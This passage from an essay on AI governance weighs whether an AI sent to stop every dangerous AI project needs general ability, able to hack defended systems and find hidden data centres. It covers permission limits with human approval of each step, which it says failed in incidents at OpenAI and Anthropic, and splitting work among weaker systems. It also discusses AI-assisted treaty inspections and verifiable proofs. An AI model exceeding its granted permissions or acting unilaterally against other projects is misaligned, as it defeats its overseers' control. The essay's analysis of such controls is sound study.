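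Arbital objects that most interesting tasks need general ability. The operators of the AI that copies fifty researchers into software forbid it to model human minds in detail, but it still has to invent a brain scanner, work out how to run the scans as software and understand what would count as an error. Stopping every dangerous AI project seems to need an even wider range of skills. The AI would have to find hidden data centres, break into well-defended systems, anticipate how their owners would respond and tell dangerous projects from harmless ones, which is partly a question of values.

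The systems of 2026 support the objection. GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI has rated a critical cybersecurity risk, is a general model that the company's researchers also use in their work, rather than a specialised hacking system.

A defender could answer that the operator can limit a general AI's permissions instead of its abilities, for example by giving it access to one network for one night, with a person approving each step. But this kind of limit failed in the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. A better option may be to divide the job among several weaker systems, such as one that searches satellite images and another that looks for software flaws, and have people decide what to do with the results. No single system would then hold all the power. However, the people would slow everything down, and if Yudkowsky is right that the task needs plans they could not have worked out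 themselves, they could not judge the plans they were approving.

### Whether AI could help people agree

Better AI might also remove some of the reasons for acting alone. OpenAI argues that an automated researcher could work on alignment and on defences against dangerous agents. The company has also put more people on such work, and its count of contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September, partly because of the Hugging Face incident.

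AI could also help with inspections, without the risk that human inspectors would take a developer's secrets home. An AI could in principle read the code inside a sealed computer, report only whether the project had broken the agreed rules, and then be erased. But both governments would have to trust that AI, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it.

They could avoid some of this by using AI where its answers are easy to check. In October OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal versions that a computer can verify. The company later withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. A wrong formal proof fails the check whatever produced it, so nobody has to trust the AI. Inspectors would not have to trust an AI that pointed them to a hidden data centre either, because they could go and look. But if the AI found none, that would do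 little to show that none existed.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about agreement for another reason. They expect that a superintelligence project would be clearly distinguishable from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. Such conditions have helped inspections work in the past. The leading commercial projects of 2026 do not fit that description. A government could create this separation by requiring developers to do their most advanced work in designated data centres, which would also give inspectors fewer places to watch.

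Even if AI sped up safety research and inspections as much as everything else, governments would still need time to negotiate. Software can draft a treaty in minutes, but legislatures have to debate it, and rival governments learn to trust each other partly by seeing each other keep promises over several years. The faster AI progresses, the more of this work governments would have to finish before the most dangerous systems arrive.
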